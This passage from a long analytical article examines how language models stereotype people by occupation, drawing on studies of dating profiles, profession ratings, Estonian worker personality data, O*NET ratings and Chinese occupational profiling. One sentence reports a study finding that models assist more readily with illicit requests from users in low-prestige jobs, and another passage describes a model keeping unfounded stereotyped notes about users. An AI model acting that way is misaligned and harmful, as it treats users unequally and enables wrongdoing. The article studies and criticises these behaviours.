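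A surprising fact may stop a model from relying on the stereotype, or unusual hobbies may give it more to write about and so less need to guess at all. Either way, the lower rate does not mean that the models described these users more accurately, because a stereotyped guess about the weightlifting teacher is more likely to be false than the same guess about a typical teacher. A model also generated 72 of the 150 profiles, so its assumptions about what people expect from each job partly determined who counted as unusual.

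The study also provides less evidence about personality than its subject suggests, because its main results do not separate stereotyped claims about a user's temperament from stereotyped claims about the user's furniture. The models were also given the user's hobbies and pets, so a guess that the software engineer is introverted could be based on the cat rather than the occupation. A cleaner test would change "software engineer" to "nurse", keep the cat and the rock climbing, and see which claims about the user's character changed.

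When Sun and colleagues asked the models directly what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the answers incorrect. The models made many more errors when writing a dating profile. A developer who checks a model only by asking what it can infer about a user would miss most of these errors.

Guesses can also persist once a model has saved them. In a small trial with two users and eight rounds of conversation, GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. The model kept the entry "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. Under the prompt's instructions, models had to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, which partly explains the growth.

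A user's stated occupation can also affect which requests a model helps with. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts* that models assist more readily with improper requests when the user's job has lower prestige.

### Judgements that depend on the profession

Models also respond differently to the same remark depending on the profession it concerns. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) repeated a set of psychology experiments from 2019 with two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one scenario, a man and a woman have each carved up a pig, and "Person X" says the man is more likely to be a butcher. The model rates from 1 to 7 how fair, just, accurate and intelligent the statement is. In the other versions, the man and woman put out a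 fire or pour concrete, and Person X says the man is more likely to be a firefighter or a construction worker.

The ratings are therefore of Person X, not the butcher. The table gives the average of the four ratings. The figures in brackets show how often the model or the human participants themselves agreed that the man was more likely to have the job.

| Rater | Butcher | Construction worker | Firefighter |
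|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.06 (0%) | 1.54 (1%) | 2.39 (61%) |
| GPT-4o | 2.85 (4%) | 3.58 (44%) | 2.50 (0%) |
| People | 3.48 (36%) | 3.82 (42%) | 3.54 (40%) |

The profession made a large and statistically significant difference to both models' ratings. Among the 604 people, the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.071). This doesn't prove that people ignore the profession, and a direct comparison between butchers and construction workers was significant. But the largest gap between professions was 0.34 points for people, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o and 1.33 for Claude.

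Claude was most lenient towards Person X when the job was firefighter, while GPT-4o was harshest for that job, so the ratings are not evidence of a shared stereotype about firefighters. Each model was most lenient about the profession for which it most often agreed with Person X, so the ratings may mostly reflect whether the model accepted the claim. Unlike people's ratings, the models' ratings also changed with the order in which the prompt mentioned the man and the woman, so a slightly different wording might well change how the professions rank.

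In the version about doctors, the man and the woman have both performed surgery. Both models always answered that the two were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave Person X a rating of 1.81 and Claude gave 1.00, compared with 2.28 from people. Vitali and Banaji consider this hypocritical because the models use gender in their own estimates. When the models were given a man and a woman and told only that one was a doctor and the other a nurse, GPT-4o typically put the chance that the man was the doctor at 73%, and Claude put it at about 67%.

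In nearly every run, both models also estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which weakens the charge of hypocrisy. If no nurses performed surgery, anyone who had performed it would have to be the doctor, whether a man or a woman, and Person X would be wrong.

Both models' starting estimates also greatly understated the gender imbalance between doctors and nurses, though they had its direction right. According to the census figures that Menz and colleagues used, 61% of doctors are men and 88% of nurses are women. The odds that the man is the doctor are therefore (0.61 × 0.88) to (0.39 × 0.12), or about 11 to 1, which is a probability of 92%.

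## How the profiles compare with real workers

GPT-4 described artists as imaginative, disorganised and easily stressed, and real artists describe themselves in much the same way. It rated accountants as the most organised of six occupations, but real accountants seem only slightly more conscientious than other workers. Rao and colleagues made neither comparison, and the survey that makes both possible came out a year after their study.

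### What Estonian workers are like

The survey by Anni and colleagues covers 263 occupations. Its participants were members of the Estonian Biobank, a research collection that includes about a fifth of Estonia's adults. Between November 2021 and April 2022, 68,540 members typed in their main job title and rated how accurately 198 statements described them. The Big Five scores are based on 60 of those statements.

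The researchers dropped occupations with fewer than 25 people and took a random 1,000 people from any occupation with more than 1,000, which left 59,027 people. They adjusted the scores for age and gender and rescaled them to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. An occupation that averages 55 is therefore half a standard deviation above what its workers' age and gender would predict. Averages for small occupations are unreliable, so they moved them towards the average of a broader occupational group. The average for an occupation with 25 people moved halfway, and the average for one with 100 people moved 6% of the way.

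For 19,989 participants, someone who knew them, usually a partner or spouse, also rated their personality. The table shows the share of each trait's variance that occupation explained, along with the three occupations with the highest average self-ratings and the three with the lowest.

| Trait | Explained (self) | Explained (others) | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 7% | 7% | Visual artists 58.5, language teachers 57.0, writers 56.9 | Crane operators 44.0, plumbers 44.7, car and van drivers 44.9 |
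| Extraversion | 4% | 4% | Advertising managers 55.1, actors 55.0, event planners 54.8 | Electronics engineers 42.0, software developers 44.9, web developers 44.9 |
| Neuroticism | 3% | 3% | Actors 57.9, visual artists 55.1, graphic designers 54.8 | Database professionals 45.2, health services managers 45.4, pilots 46.1 |
| Agreeableness | 2% | 3% | Electronics engineers 55.7, web developers 54.6, psychologists 54.3 | Sales workers 46.7, entrepreneurs 47.1, estate agents 47.3 |
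| Conscientiousness | 2% | 3% | Ships' engineers 53.9, dental assistants 53.7, construction managers 53.5 | Visual artists 45.6, electronics engineers 45.9, graphic designers 46.0 |

Most occupations are much less distinctive than these. According to Anni and colleagues, 57% of them had all five averages within 3 points of 50. They count 11 occupations with at least one average 5 or more points from 50, although their tables list at least 17.

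Workers' ratings of themselves and ratings by others, such as spouses, produced similar rankings of the occupations, with correlations from 0.63 for agreeableness to 0.90 for openness. The differences between occupations therefore aren't just a matter of how people like to see themselves. However, a spouse knows what the person does for a living, and may describe an accountant as careful partly for that reason.

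Adjusting for age and gender reduces some of the differences between occupations. Occupation explained 3% of the variance in neuroticism and 4% in extraversion with the adjustment, and 7% in each without it. The unadjusted figures are arguably the better comparison for a model that describes the people who hold a job, since most of them may be women or young.

*Ametite isiksuseprofiilid ning inimese-ameti sarnasus 2024. aasta kevadise tööturu ja palgauuringu andmetel* (Murumets, 2026) repeated the exercise with 2,864 people in 57 occupations, using an Estonian job-market survey. The occupations' averages correlated with the earlier ones at 0.76 for openness, 0.51 for neuroticism, 0.50 for extraversion and 0.34 for conscientiousness. The correlation for agreeableness was −0.11, which is not statistically significant. The survey had only forty personality statements, chosen because they had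 best distinguished occupations in the earlier study, and few of them concerned agreeableness or conscientiousness. Anni co-supervised this student paper, so it is a useful check but not a fully independent one.

### Whether GPT-4 had the direction right

The type test that GPT-4 answered matches the Big Five only loosely, with intuitive corresponding to openness, judging to conscientiousness, feeling to agreeableness and turbulent to neuroticism. The match is probably worst for feeling, because the thinking–feeling scale is about how people make decisions, and someone who decides by logic can still be kind.

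GPT-4's scores are not comparable with those from the Estonian survey. GPT-4's score of 68 for accountants on judging reflects only mild agreement that they are organised, whereas a 68 in the survey would put them 1.8 standard deviations above the average worker, further from the average than any occupation in the table.

Whether an occupation scores high or low on a trait can depend on the reference point. GPT-4's artists scored above the midpoint for turbulence but below "people", so they were stress-prone relative to the midpoint but calmer than people in general. Because the survey compares workers with other workers, I am inclined to trust comparisons between occupations most, and the table uses those.

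| GPT-4's group | How GPT-4 described it among the six | Nearest surveyed group | Survey averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | Most imaginative, most turbulent, least organised | Visual artists | Openness 58.5, neuroticism 55.1, conscientiousness 45.6 |
| Accountants | Most organised, most practical | Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | Openness 45.9 |
| Doctors | Second most organised, leaning towards feeling | Two mixed groups of health professionals | Conscientiousness 53.3 in one, agreeableness 53.4 in the other |
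| Mathematicians | Most introverted, most inclined to thinking | Software developers | Extraversion 44.9, agreeableness 53.0 |
| Barbers | Near the midpoint on four of five scales | Hairdressers | Not among the ten highest or lowest on any trait |

GPT-4's profile of artists is the clearest match with real workers. It had the direction right on all three traits for which the article gives an average. On the statement "Need a creative outlet", visual artists had the highest average of all 263 occupations (63.4) and accounting clerks the lowest (45.3), which fits GPT-4's contrast between imaginative artists and practical accountants.

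The evidence on barbers and doctors is limited. The article prints only the ten highest and ten lowest occupations on each trait, and hairdressers and doctors are in none of these lists. Hairdressers' average extraversion should therefore lie between 46.2 and 53.6. That is consistent with GPT-4's bland profile of barbers, but most occupations fall in that range too. The two groups of health professionals fit GPT-4's profile of doctors, although neither consists specifically of doctors.

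Mathematicians have no good counterpart in the survey data. The closest group by name, 50 statistical and mathematical associate professionals, appears in the printed tables only once, with the highest average of any occupation for believing "that we should be tough on crime". Software developers are a possible substitute because GPT-4 gave them the same INTJ type. Real developers are indeed introverted, but the J for "judging" looks wrong. A related group of developers and analysts was among the ten least conscientious occupations, at 46.5, and the 101 developers in Murumets's data averaged 47.5. The T for "thinking" is unclear because developers were unusually agreeable in the first survey and slightly disagreeable in the second.

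### The organised accountant

GPT-4 probably overemphasised how organised accountants are. Accounting associate professionals, one of the largest groups in the survey, are not among the ten most conscientious occupations, so their average can't exceed 52.7. In Murumets's data, 75 professional accountants averaged 51.2, with a standard error of 0.9, barely distinguishable from the average worker. Conscientiousness was one of the less reliable scores in that study, but neither source suggests a large difference between accountants and the average worker.

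GPT-4's six occupations also differed more on judging than on any other scale. Among real workers, occupation explains only 2% of the variance in conscientiousness, compared with 7% for openness. GPT-4's wide spread on judging is partly due to the choice of occupations, because real visual artists are the least conscientious of the 263 occupations.

One possible explanation is that GPT-4 described what accounting requires. Anni and colleagues compared their averages with older O\*NET ratings, in which workers and experts judged how important various work styles were in each job. Across 213 occupations, workers' average conscientiousness correlated at only 0.08 with the importance of attention to detail and 0.18 with the importance of dependability. They suggest that employers want conscientious people in every job, so the trait does little to distinguish one job from another. If so, a model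 that infers personality from job requirements would describe the ideal accountant well but exaggerate how much typical accountants differ from other people.

### How much occupations overlap

Suppose a trait has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the population, and occupation explains a share v of its variance. Occupation averages then have a standard deviation of √v, and people within an occupation have a standard deviation of √(1 − v). A job one between-occupation standard deviation above the population average has an average of √v, and its workers are distinctly but not extremely high on the trait.

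If scores follow a normal distribution, the share of the job's workers who fall below the population average is Φ(−√v / √(1 − v)), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution below a given point. With v = 0.05, the job's average is 0.224 and the standard deviation within the job is 0.975. Their ratio is 0.229, and Φ(−0.229) is about 0.41. So even in a job with a distinctly extraverted workforce, about two in five workers would be less extraverted than the average person.

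The table repeats the calculation with the published shares, converting the averages to the survey's scale.

| Trait | v | Average in such a job | Workers below the population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.07 | 52.6 | 39% |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | 52.0 | 42% |
| Neuroticism | 0.03 | 51.7 | 43% |
| Agreeableness | 0.02 | 51.4 | 44% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.02 | 51.4 | 44% |
| "Want to be in charge" | 0.12 | 53.5 | 36% |

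The last row shows the statement that varied most between occupations. Managers scored highest on it, and filing clerks and kitchen helpers scored near the bottom. The normal distribution is a less accurate approximation for one statement than for a trait score.

Occupations with more extreme average scores overlap less with the general population. Visual artists average 58.5 for openness with a standard deviation of 9.5, so about 19% should score below the population average of 50. By the same calculation, 32% of the 876 software developers should score above the population average for extraversion. A narrower belief about an occupation can be true of nearly everyone in it. Visual artists' average for needing a creative outlet is 2.3 of their own standard deviations above 50, so very few of them can be below 50.

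Other estimates of v do not change the result much. Anni and colleagues cite two British studies, one with shares of 1% to 4% and one with 7% to 10%, and Murumets found 3% to 11%. The last range is somewhat inflated because random differences between small groups also count as explained variance. With 57 occupations and 2,864 people, these differences would contribute about 2% even if the occupations did not differ at all, compared with about 0.4% in the larger survey. As v rises from 1% to 11%, the share of workers on the "wrong" side of the average in our example job falls from 46% to 36%.

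### Whether people's stereotypes are accurate

Both universities behind the survey presented it as confirming stereotypes. The University of Edinburgh's *Personality traits that typify job roles revealed in study* calls stereotypes about the personalities typical of different jobs "largely true". In the University of Tartu's *Personality profiles of hundreds of professions published in new study*, Anni says that many of these perceptions are quite accurate.

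The survey can't fully support this, because nobody asked the participants or anyone else what they believed about other people's jobs. The researchers compared the results with expectations from earlier studies and judged most of the results intuitive, but it is easy to find a result intuitive after seeing it. Some results also went against expectations, most obviously that electronics engineers scored highest on agreeableness.

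A proper test would have people estimate the average extraversion of, say, barbers and accountants before seeing any data. Researchers could then check whether the estimates rank the occupations correctly and whether they exaggerate the differences between them.

Personality surveys of workers can only partly test existing ratings of how society views occupations. People see nurses as warm, and the survey averages are consistent with this to the extent that agreeableness captures warmth. In Murumets's data, nurses averaged 53.5 for agreeableness, and healthcare assistants had the highest average of the 57 occupations, at 55.5. Competence, the other main dimension in those ratings, has no Big Five counterpart, so a personality survey can't show whether doctors deserve their reputation for it. The belief that politicians are dishonest is also untested, because the Estonian sample had too few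 legislators to include them.

### GPT-4 and British opinion

Testing a model on prestige is different from testing it on personality, because prestige consists of people's opinions. If the British public looks up to judges, then judges have prestige, and a survey of judges could not prove otherwise. A model is therefore right about prestige if it matches public opinion, but if it matches public opinion about personality, it may be repeating a shared mistake.

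Gmyrek and colleagues ran this test for the International Labour Organization. They had 1,219 people in the UK rate the prestige of occupations from 0 to 100, and another 1,210 rate their value to society. The 580 titles included a few non-occupations, such as "student", and some crimes, such as human trafficking. GPT-4 rated each title fifty times, with instructions to answer as an average UK resident.

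GPT-4's average ratings of occupations correlated with the public's at 0.92 for prestige and 0.89 for social value. The correlations were weakest for clerical jobs, at 0.68 for prestige and 0.72 for social value. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings than the public, averaging 54.1 to the public's 45.9 for prestige and 63.5 to 48.9 for social value.

To correct for the higher ratings, the researchers measured how many standard deviations each title's rating was from the average of its own set, either GPT-4's or the public's. GPT-4 and the public still differed by more than half a standard deviation on 110 titles for prestige and 132 for social value, or about a fifth of the list.

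- **Overestimated:** GPT-4 rated data miners and charity collectors too high on both measures. It also overestimated the social value of several digital jobs, including email marketers, online video creators and people who train chatbots. The public gave chatbot trainers 28.9 for social value and GPT-4 gave them 60.5.
- **Underestimated:** GPT-4 rated lifeguards too low on both measures, ships' captains too low on prestige, and firefighters too low on social value. It also gave almost all illegal occupations exactly 0 for prestige, while the public usually allowed them a few points.

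The ratings of lifeguards' social value show why the adjustment matters. The public's rating is 20 points above its average for all titles, while GPT-4's is only 6.5 points above its own average, even though the raw ratings are nearly the same (69.2 from the public and 70.0 from GPT-4).

GPT-4's fifty answers for each job title were far more alike than the answers of different people, so they do not represent the range of British opinion. Its average answers were closest to those of white respondents aged 25 and over. They were furthest from those of non-white men, and from those of non-white women aged 55 and over. Telling GPT-4 to answer as a non-white man over 55 barely improved the match with that group.

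These results make it plausible that GPT-4 has also learned the personality reputations of well-known jobs, but they don't show how well those reputations match the workers. Suppose a model's personality ratings correlate at 0.9 with public beliefs, and those beliefs correlate at 0.5 with workers' real averages. The correlation between the model's ratings and the real averages could then be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83.

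### What an accurate average can tell us

A profile that matches real averages carries information. Anni and colleagues point out that explaining 7% of the variance is equivalent to a correlation of 0.26, which is high for a link between a personality trait and a concrete life outcome. If you guessed that a random visual artist was more open than a random crane operator, you would be right about 87% of the time.

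Most comparisons are much less lopsided. If one job is one between-occupation standard deviation above another in openness, a randomly chosen worker from the first job would be more open than one from the second only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A short conversation with both people would probably be a better guide to which of them is more open than their job titles.

An accurate profile also doesn't explain why an occupation has the average it does. Pilots are among the least neurotic workers in the survey. Calm people may be drawn to flying, but Estonia's flight academy also screens applicants for stress tolerance and turns some anxious people away. Because few anxious people become pilots, the low average doesn't show how well they would do the job.

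Occupations with higher average conscientiousness or extraversion tended to have less variation in that trait, with correlations of −0.42 and −0.32 respectively. Anni and colleagues take this as a sign of stricter selection, though they note that workers might also develop the traits that demanding jobs require.

Murumets found little sign that people grow into their occupation's profile. People with five to nine years in their profession were closer to its average extraversion than those with less than a year, but length of experience explained only 0.5% of the variation in how close people were. Those with ten or more years were not the closest. Because the study compared different people at one time, it can't show whether people changed to fit their profession or those who didn't fit left.

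### Beyond Estonia

The Estonian data are good evidence that personality differs between occupations in at least one country, and that other people can see the differences. They are less reliable as a guide to the whole Estonian workforce, because managers and professionals were over-represented, about 70% of participants were women, and the researchers left out people who answered in Russian.

Anni and colleagues found that their Estonian results partly matched those of a British study by Wolfram. Across 217 occupations, the rank correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.71 for the five traits. After they adjusted the Estonian scores for age and gender, the correlations ranged from 0.25 for agreeableness to 0.63 for openness. The British study used only three statements per trait, so differences between the questionnaires may explain part of the disagreement.

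Data from these two countries can't show how large the differences are elsewhere. Anni and colleagues expect smaller differences in countries where people tend to follow their parents into a job, and larger ones where people change jobs easily or receive a lot of career advice. They think the broad patterns apply to other Western democracies with market economies. This seems reasonable for openness but much less certain for agreeableness.

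Estonia's electronics engineers were the most agreeable workers in the survey, whereas Wolfram found electrical engineers among the least agreeable in Britain. Such differences between countries limit what the comparison can show about a language model, which may have learned about occupations mainly from British or American text. A model that describes engineers as blunt could be right about Britain and wrong about Estonia.

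## Career guidance: occupational databases rated by language models

Public career guidance already uses personality profiles made by language models. In December 2025, Putka and colleagues described how three models rated 21 traits for 891 occupations, producing ratings for version 30.1 of O\*NET. The career site My Next Move now lists traits from the new set. A Chinese team has since used a similar method to profile 1,636 occupations.

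### What the O\*NET ratings measure

O\*NET's traits, which it calls "work styles", include empathy, attention to detail and tolerance for ambiguity. Ratings run from −3 to +3 and indicate how much a high level of the trait would harm or help someone's performance in the job. A rating of 0 means that the trait makes little or no difference. When training the human raters, Putka and colleagues gave the example of someone meditating in an empty room, where being sociable is irrelevant.

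The ratings therefore describe the ideal worker only in a narrow sense. Raters were told to focus on the job's formal tasks and to ignore whether a trait would make someone satisfied or likely to stay. Career guidance is largely about those two things. O\*NET's interest profiles cover them better, since Holland's theory is about satisfaction as well as performance.

The scale also has no units. A rating of +3 for social orientation means "very beneficial", but nobody can convert that into the chance that a shy person will fail at the job.

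### The expert standard

Putka and colleagues first collected human ratings to compare with the models' ratings. They picked 125 occupations that resembled the whole database in their mix of fields and in how much preparation they require. Five academics who study personality at work rated each occupation on all 21 traits, for a total of 2,625 combinations of trait and occupation. Eight trained O\*NET analysts did the same, to show how well a more traditional method would perform.

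The experts read each occupation's description, main tasks and most important skills. They discussed their disagreements over a first set of 25 occupations, then rated the other 100 independently. The researchers left out an expert's rating if it was at least two points from the average of the others, which happened for 16% of the combinations.

The experts' average ratings were fairly reliable, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The exception was dependability, at 0.57, because the experts considered it beneficial or very beneficial in 95% of the occupations. When nearly every job gets a similar rating, small disagreements between experts can change the jobs' ranking.

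The expert ratings that Putka and colleagues call the "gold standard" are opinions. Nobody measured whether sociable barbers cut hair better or keep more customers. The models' accuracy figures measure how well the models agree with experts who read much of the same information.

### Choosing a method

The researchers compared many ways to reproduce the expert ratings. The table shows the average correlation with the experts over the 21 traits.

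| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Nine formulas based on earlier ratings of which traits suit which activities and conditions | 0.38 to 0.56 |
| A regression using three other O\*NET measures for each trait | 0.71 |
| Four prompts without example occupations | 0.69 to 0.70 |
| Four prompts with example occupations | 0.77 |
| A prompt with a wider range of examples for each trait | 0.82 |
| The same prompt with three models, after rescaling | 0.84 |

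A simple regression did about as well as a language model given no examples. The comparison somewhat favours the regression, because the researchers fitted it to the same 125 occupations. Even so, O\*NET's existing data on skills, interests and activities seem to have been enough to recover much of what the model inferred about personality.

Adding examples improved the prompts more than any other change. Adding information about skills and working conditions made almost no difference, and asking the model to reason step by step didn't help.

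The final prompt told the model it was an expert in personality measurement and job analysis. It then gave the definition of one trait, followed by the occupation's title, description, common job titles and main tasks. The model had to output a whole number from 5 (very detrimental) to 35 (very beneficial). Dividing by 5 and subtracting 4 converts this to the −3 to +3 scale. The researchers used the 5-to-35 scale because models tend to give whole numbers on a seven-point scale, whereas the average of five experts' ratings usually falls between whole numbers.

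Each prompt also listed occupations that the experts had placed at various points on the scale. For humility, nannies were at 27–28, emergency physicians at 15 and actors at 10. After conversion, these scores mean that humility is mildly helpful for nannies, somewhat harmful for emergency physicians and clearly harmful for actors.

Three models released in 2024, two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each answered every prompt three times. Each rating of a trait for an occupation is based on the average of these nine answers, so the database required over 168,000 answers. Putka and colleagues estimate that averaging made the ratings much more repeatable, raising their reliability from 0.82 for one answer from one model to 0.98 for all nine.

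### Rescaling the models' ratings

Before rescaling, the models gave higher average ratings than the experts on all 21 traits. The gap was largest for initiative, where the models averaged 1.71 and the experts 1.03. GPT-4's ratings were similarly high when Gmyrek and colleagues asked it to rate the prestige of occupations.

The researchers corrected this in four steps, separately for each trait:

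1. Add 4 to the models' average rating and raise the result to a power of 2, 3 or 4, chosen to match the skew of the expert ratings. Two traits did not need this step.
2. Subtract the mean of these transformed ratings in the 125 occupations, and divide by their standard deviation.
3. Multiply by the standard deviation of the expert ratings and add the experts' mean.
4. Limit the result to the range from −3 to +3.

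For optimism, the power is 4. The transformed ratings have a mean of 831.3 and a standard deviation of 432.6, and the expert ratings have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.80. If the models rate an occupation 2.0, its transformed rating is (2 + 4)⁴, or 1,296, which is 1.07 standard deviations above the mean. The final rating is therefore 0.70 + 1.07 × 0.80, or 1.56. An initial rating of 1.0 becomes 0.32.

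Rescaling makes the general level and spread of the ratings similar to those of the experts. But it applies the same formula to every occupation, and that formula preserves their order. If the models wrongly rate surgeons below nurses on some trait, rescaling can change the size of the gap but can't reverse it.

### How closely the models matched the experts

The prompts contained some of the answers, because the example occupations came from the same 125 the researchers used for testing. Putka and colleagues therefore recalculated each correlation without the occupations that appeared as examples for that trait. The table shows the five traits with the highest correlations in the full sample and the five with the lowest.

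| Trait | Models, all 125 occupations | Models, examples removed | Analysts, examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership orientation | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Social orientation | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Innovation | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Empathy | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Intellectual curiosity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Adaptability | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Perseverance | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Initiative | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
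| Humility | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Dependability | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Average of all 21 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The other eleven traits had correlations from 0.81 to 0.88 in the full sample. The models did best on traits with an obvious connection to the work, such as leadership for supervisors. With the examples removed, the analysts agreed slightly more closely with the experts than the models did on adaptability, humility, dependability and self-control.

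Even the figures without the examples are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the prompt by comparing its results with those of the same experts. They are still high enough to make the method a reasonable substitute for the analysts.

After rescaling, 82% of the models' ratings were within half a point of the experts' ratings, averaged across traits. The average difference was zero for every trait because the rescaling guarantees it.

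The average difference between the models' and the experts' ratings was small in every field, ranging from −0.21 for building and grounds cleaning, where the models gave lower ratings, to +0.18 for the life, physical and social sciences. The first figure is based on only three occupations and the second on seven.

In the eight occupations that need little or no preparation, the models rated dependability 0.37 points lower than the experts did, perseverance 0.40 lower and optimism 0.39 higher. Putka and colleagues warn against reading much into such a small sample. But the gap for dependability is over three times its rough standard error, and it resembles a familiar prejudice about people in unskilled jobs. I would want it tested on more occupations before dismissing it.

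### What the human review changed

One of the five experts, the psychologist Fred Oswald, reviewed the complete set of 18,711 draft ratings. The researchers flagged 575 of them for closer attention, for one or more of these reasons:

- The models and the experts differed by at least one point.
- The models disagreed strongly with one another.
- The new rating was far from O\*NET's previous rating of a similar trait, relative to other occupations.

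Oswald changed 249 ratings, or 1.3% of the total. Most changes were tiny, with half between −0.10 and +0.07. Dependability had the most changes (37) and intellectual curiosity had none. Office and administrative support had the most of any field (32), followed by production (29). The largest change raised the cautiousness rating for one healthcare occupation by 2.43 points, so the review corrected at least one serious mistake.

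Every change was to a flagged rating. Perhaps the other 18,136 were all fine, but it is hard for one person to stay critical through that many numbers, especially when a draft answer is already given. Oswald reported that when the models and the experts disagreed, the models were almost always right. That is encouraging, but it also raises the question of how good the gold standard was.

The flags can only reveal disagreements, and 772 of the 891 occupations had no expert ratings to compare with. If all three models shared a mistake about one of those occupations, and the old ratings contained the same mistake or had no similar trait, nothing would have drawn attention to it.

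### Barbers, mathematicians and doctors

Dependability and attention to detail are rated near the top for most jobs, so a list of the highest-rated traits does little to distinguish one occupation from another. O\*NET therefore also ranks traits by how distinctive they are. It considers only traits rated at least 2.0 and lists first those that the fewest occupations share.

For mathematicians, My Next Move lists innovation, perseverance, achievement orientation, intellectual curiosity, attention to detail and dependability. This order fits the ranking rule because at most about a quarter of occupations reach 2.0 on each of the first four traits, compared with about three quarters for attention to detail and 95% for dependability.

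For barbers, My Next Move lists social orientation, dependability, attention to detail, cooperation, optimism and empathy. Attention to detail would come before dependability if it had qualified, so its rating was probably below 2.0. That would put barbers in roughly the bottom quarter of occupations for this trait, which is surprising because their work includes shaving customers.

In 2012, My Next Move listed barbers' traits as dependability, attention to detail, self-control, concern for others, cooperation and integrity. Social orientation and optimism have since replaced self-control and integrity. O\*NET also changed the set of traits, the rating scale and the way it selects traits for display, so the new list doesn't show that the models rate barbers differently from the earlier human raters.

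O\*NET divides doctors into specialties, and the prompts include some of the expert ratings for them as examples. On the −3 to +3 scale, the experts gave emergency physicians about 2.5 for leadership and adaptability, 2 for tolerance for ambiguity and −1 for humility. They gave paediatric surgeons about 2.5 for integrity but only 1.5 for empathy, compared with 2.5 for registered nurses. Americans' free descriptions of doctors and nurses contain a similar contrast. The experts may be right that nursing requires more empathy, or they may share the stereotype.

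The experts also rated statisticians, whose work is close to that of mathematicians, at 0 for social orientation, meaning that being sociable neither helps nor hurts their work. This is easy to confuse with GPT-4's description of mathematicians as introverted, but the rating gives an outgoing student no reason to avoid statistics.

### A database of Chinese occupations

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling*, profiled every occupation in China's 2022 official classification on the Big Five and on RIASEC interests. They suggest using the results for career counselling and for matching people to jobs. Their method has four main steps:

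1. A search system and a model find the five O\*NET occupations most similar to the Chinese one.
2. The system looks up O\*NET's interest scores for those five occupations and, where available, their workers' average Big Five scores from the Estonian survey by Anni and colleagues. These human scores serve as anchors, or reference points, in the prompt.
3. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5 rate the occupation separately, in the roles of a vocational psychologist, a human resources specialist and a career counsellor. They see the anchors but have to justify any departure from them.
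4. If the three ratings for any trait or interest are too far apart, an arbitrator reads the justifications and decides on the whole profile. Otherwise, the final scores are the averages.

DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the three raters, was also the arbitrator and decided 309 of the 1,636 profiles. This meant it settled disagreements between its own ratings and those of the other two models.

The interest scores had correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with those of matching O\*NET occupations. The personality scores matched much less well. In the table, the correlations with workers cover 798 occupations with a match in the Estonian survey. Rater agreement equals 1 when the three models agree perfectly. The last two columns show standard deviations between occupations on a five-point scale.

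| Trait | Correlation with workers | Rater agreement | Spread in the database | Rough spread among real workers' averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Extraversion | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Neuroticism | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

The last column gives new estimates of the standard deviation of occupation averages. For openness, occupation explained 7% of the variance among Estonian workers, and the human sample reported by Sakai and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.66, which gives an estimate of about √0.07 × 0.66, or 0.17. The estimates for the other traits use the same method. Because they combine data from different countries and questionnaires, only large differences are meaningful.

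The models' ratings vary between occupations almost four times as much as real workers' averages would on openness, and about four times as much on agreeableness. This may be partly legitimate, because the prompt asked about the ideal worker, and ideal workers could differ more between jobs than actual workers do. However, a career counsellor who used the database to tell clients what their future colleagues would be like would badly exaggerate the differences between occupations.

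Han and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.86 with the Estonian data when they pool all five traits. In both sets of data, nearly every occupation scores higher on conscientiousness than on neuroticism, which raises the pooled correlation. The high figure therefore doesn't show that the models can tell which occupations are more conscientious than others.

### What happened without the human anchors

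The prompt included Estonian workers' actual scores, which were also the standard for judging the results, so Han and colleagues call their correlations an upper bound. Even with those scores in the prompt, the correlation for agreeableness was only 0.25. Errors in matching occupations between countries probably explain some of this, and real differences between China and Estonia may also contribute.

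To test the effect of the anchors, Han and colleagues had the models rate 200 occupations again with some or all of the anchors removed. Without any anchors, the ratings drifted towards the same ideal personality for every job. Average conscientiousness rose from 4.39 to 4.66 out of 5, and neuroticism fell from 1.89 to 1.70.

Asking for an ideal worker encourages this. The prompt also specified that most occupations should score between 1.5 and 2.5 on neuroticism. The low neuroticism scores therefore result partly from this instruction and are weak evidence of what the models associate with each job.

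On the other three traits, removing the personality anchors, which were based on data from real workers, instead made the models' ratings differ even more between occupations. The standard deviation between occupations grew from 0.54 to 0.76 for openness, from 0.50 to 0.64 for extraversion, and from 0.39 to 0.55 for agreeableness, while the average for openness barely moved. This is some of the most direct evidence that models exaggerate personality differences between jobs, although it again concerns ideal workers.

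Removing the personality anchors also made the models agree more with one another. For agreeableness, rater agreement rose from 0.66 to 0.83. This is probably because the models started with similar assumptions and differed in how far they adjusted them to fit the human data. Agreement between models is a poor measure of accuracy if it can rise when they have less evidence.

A next step would be to correlate the scores from the runs without anchors with the Estonian averages, to show how well the models estimate workers' personalities without being given the answers. A survey of Chinese workers would provide a better comparison. Han and colleagues had no Chinese human data on these occupations, and they recommend having Chinese experts rate a sample of the occupations.

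### What remains of a stereotype

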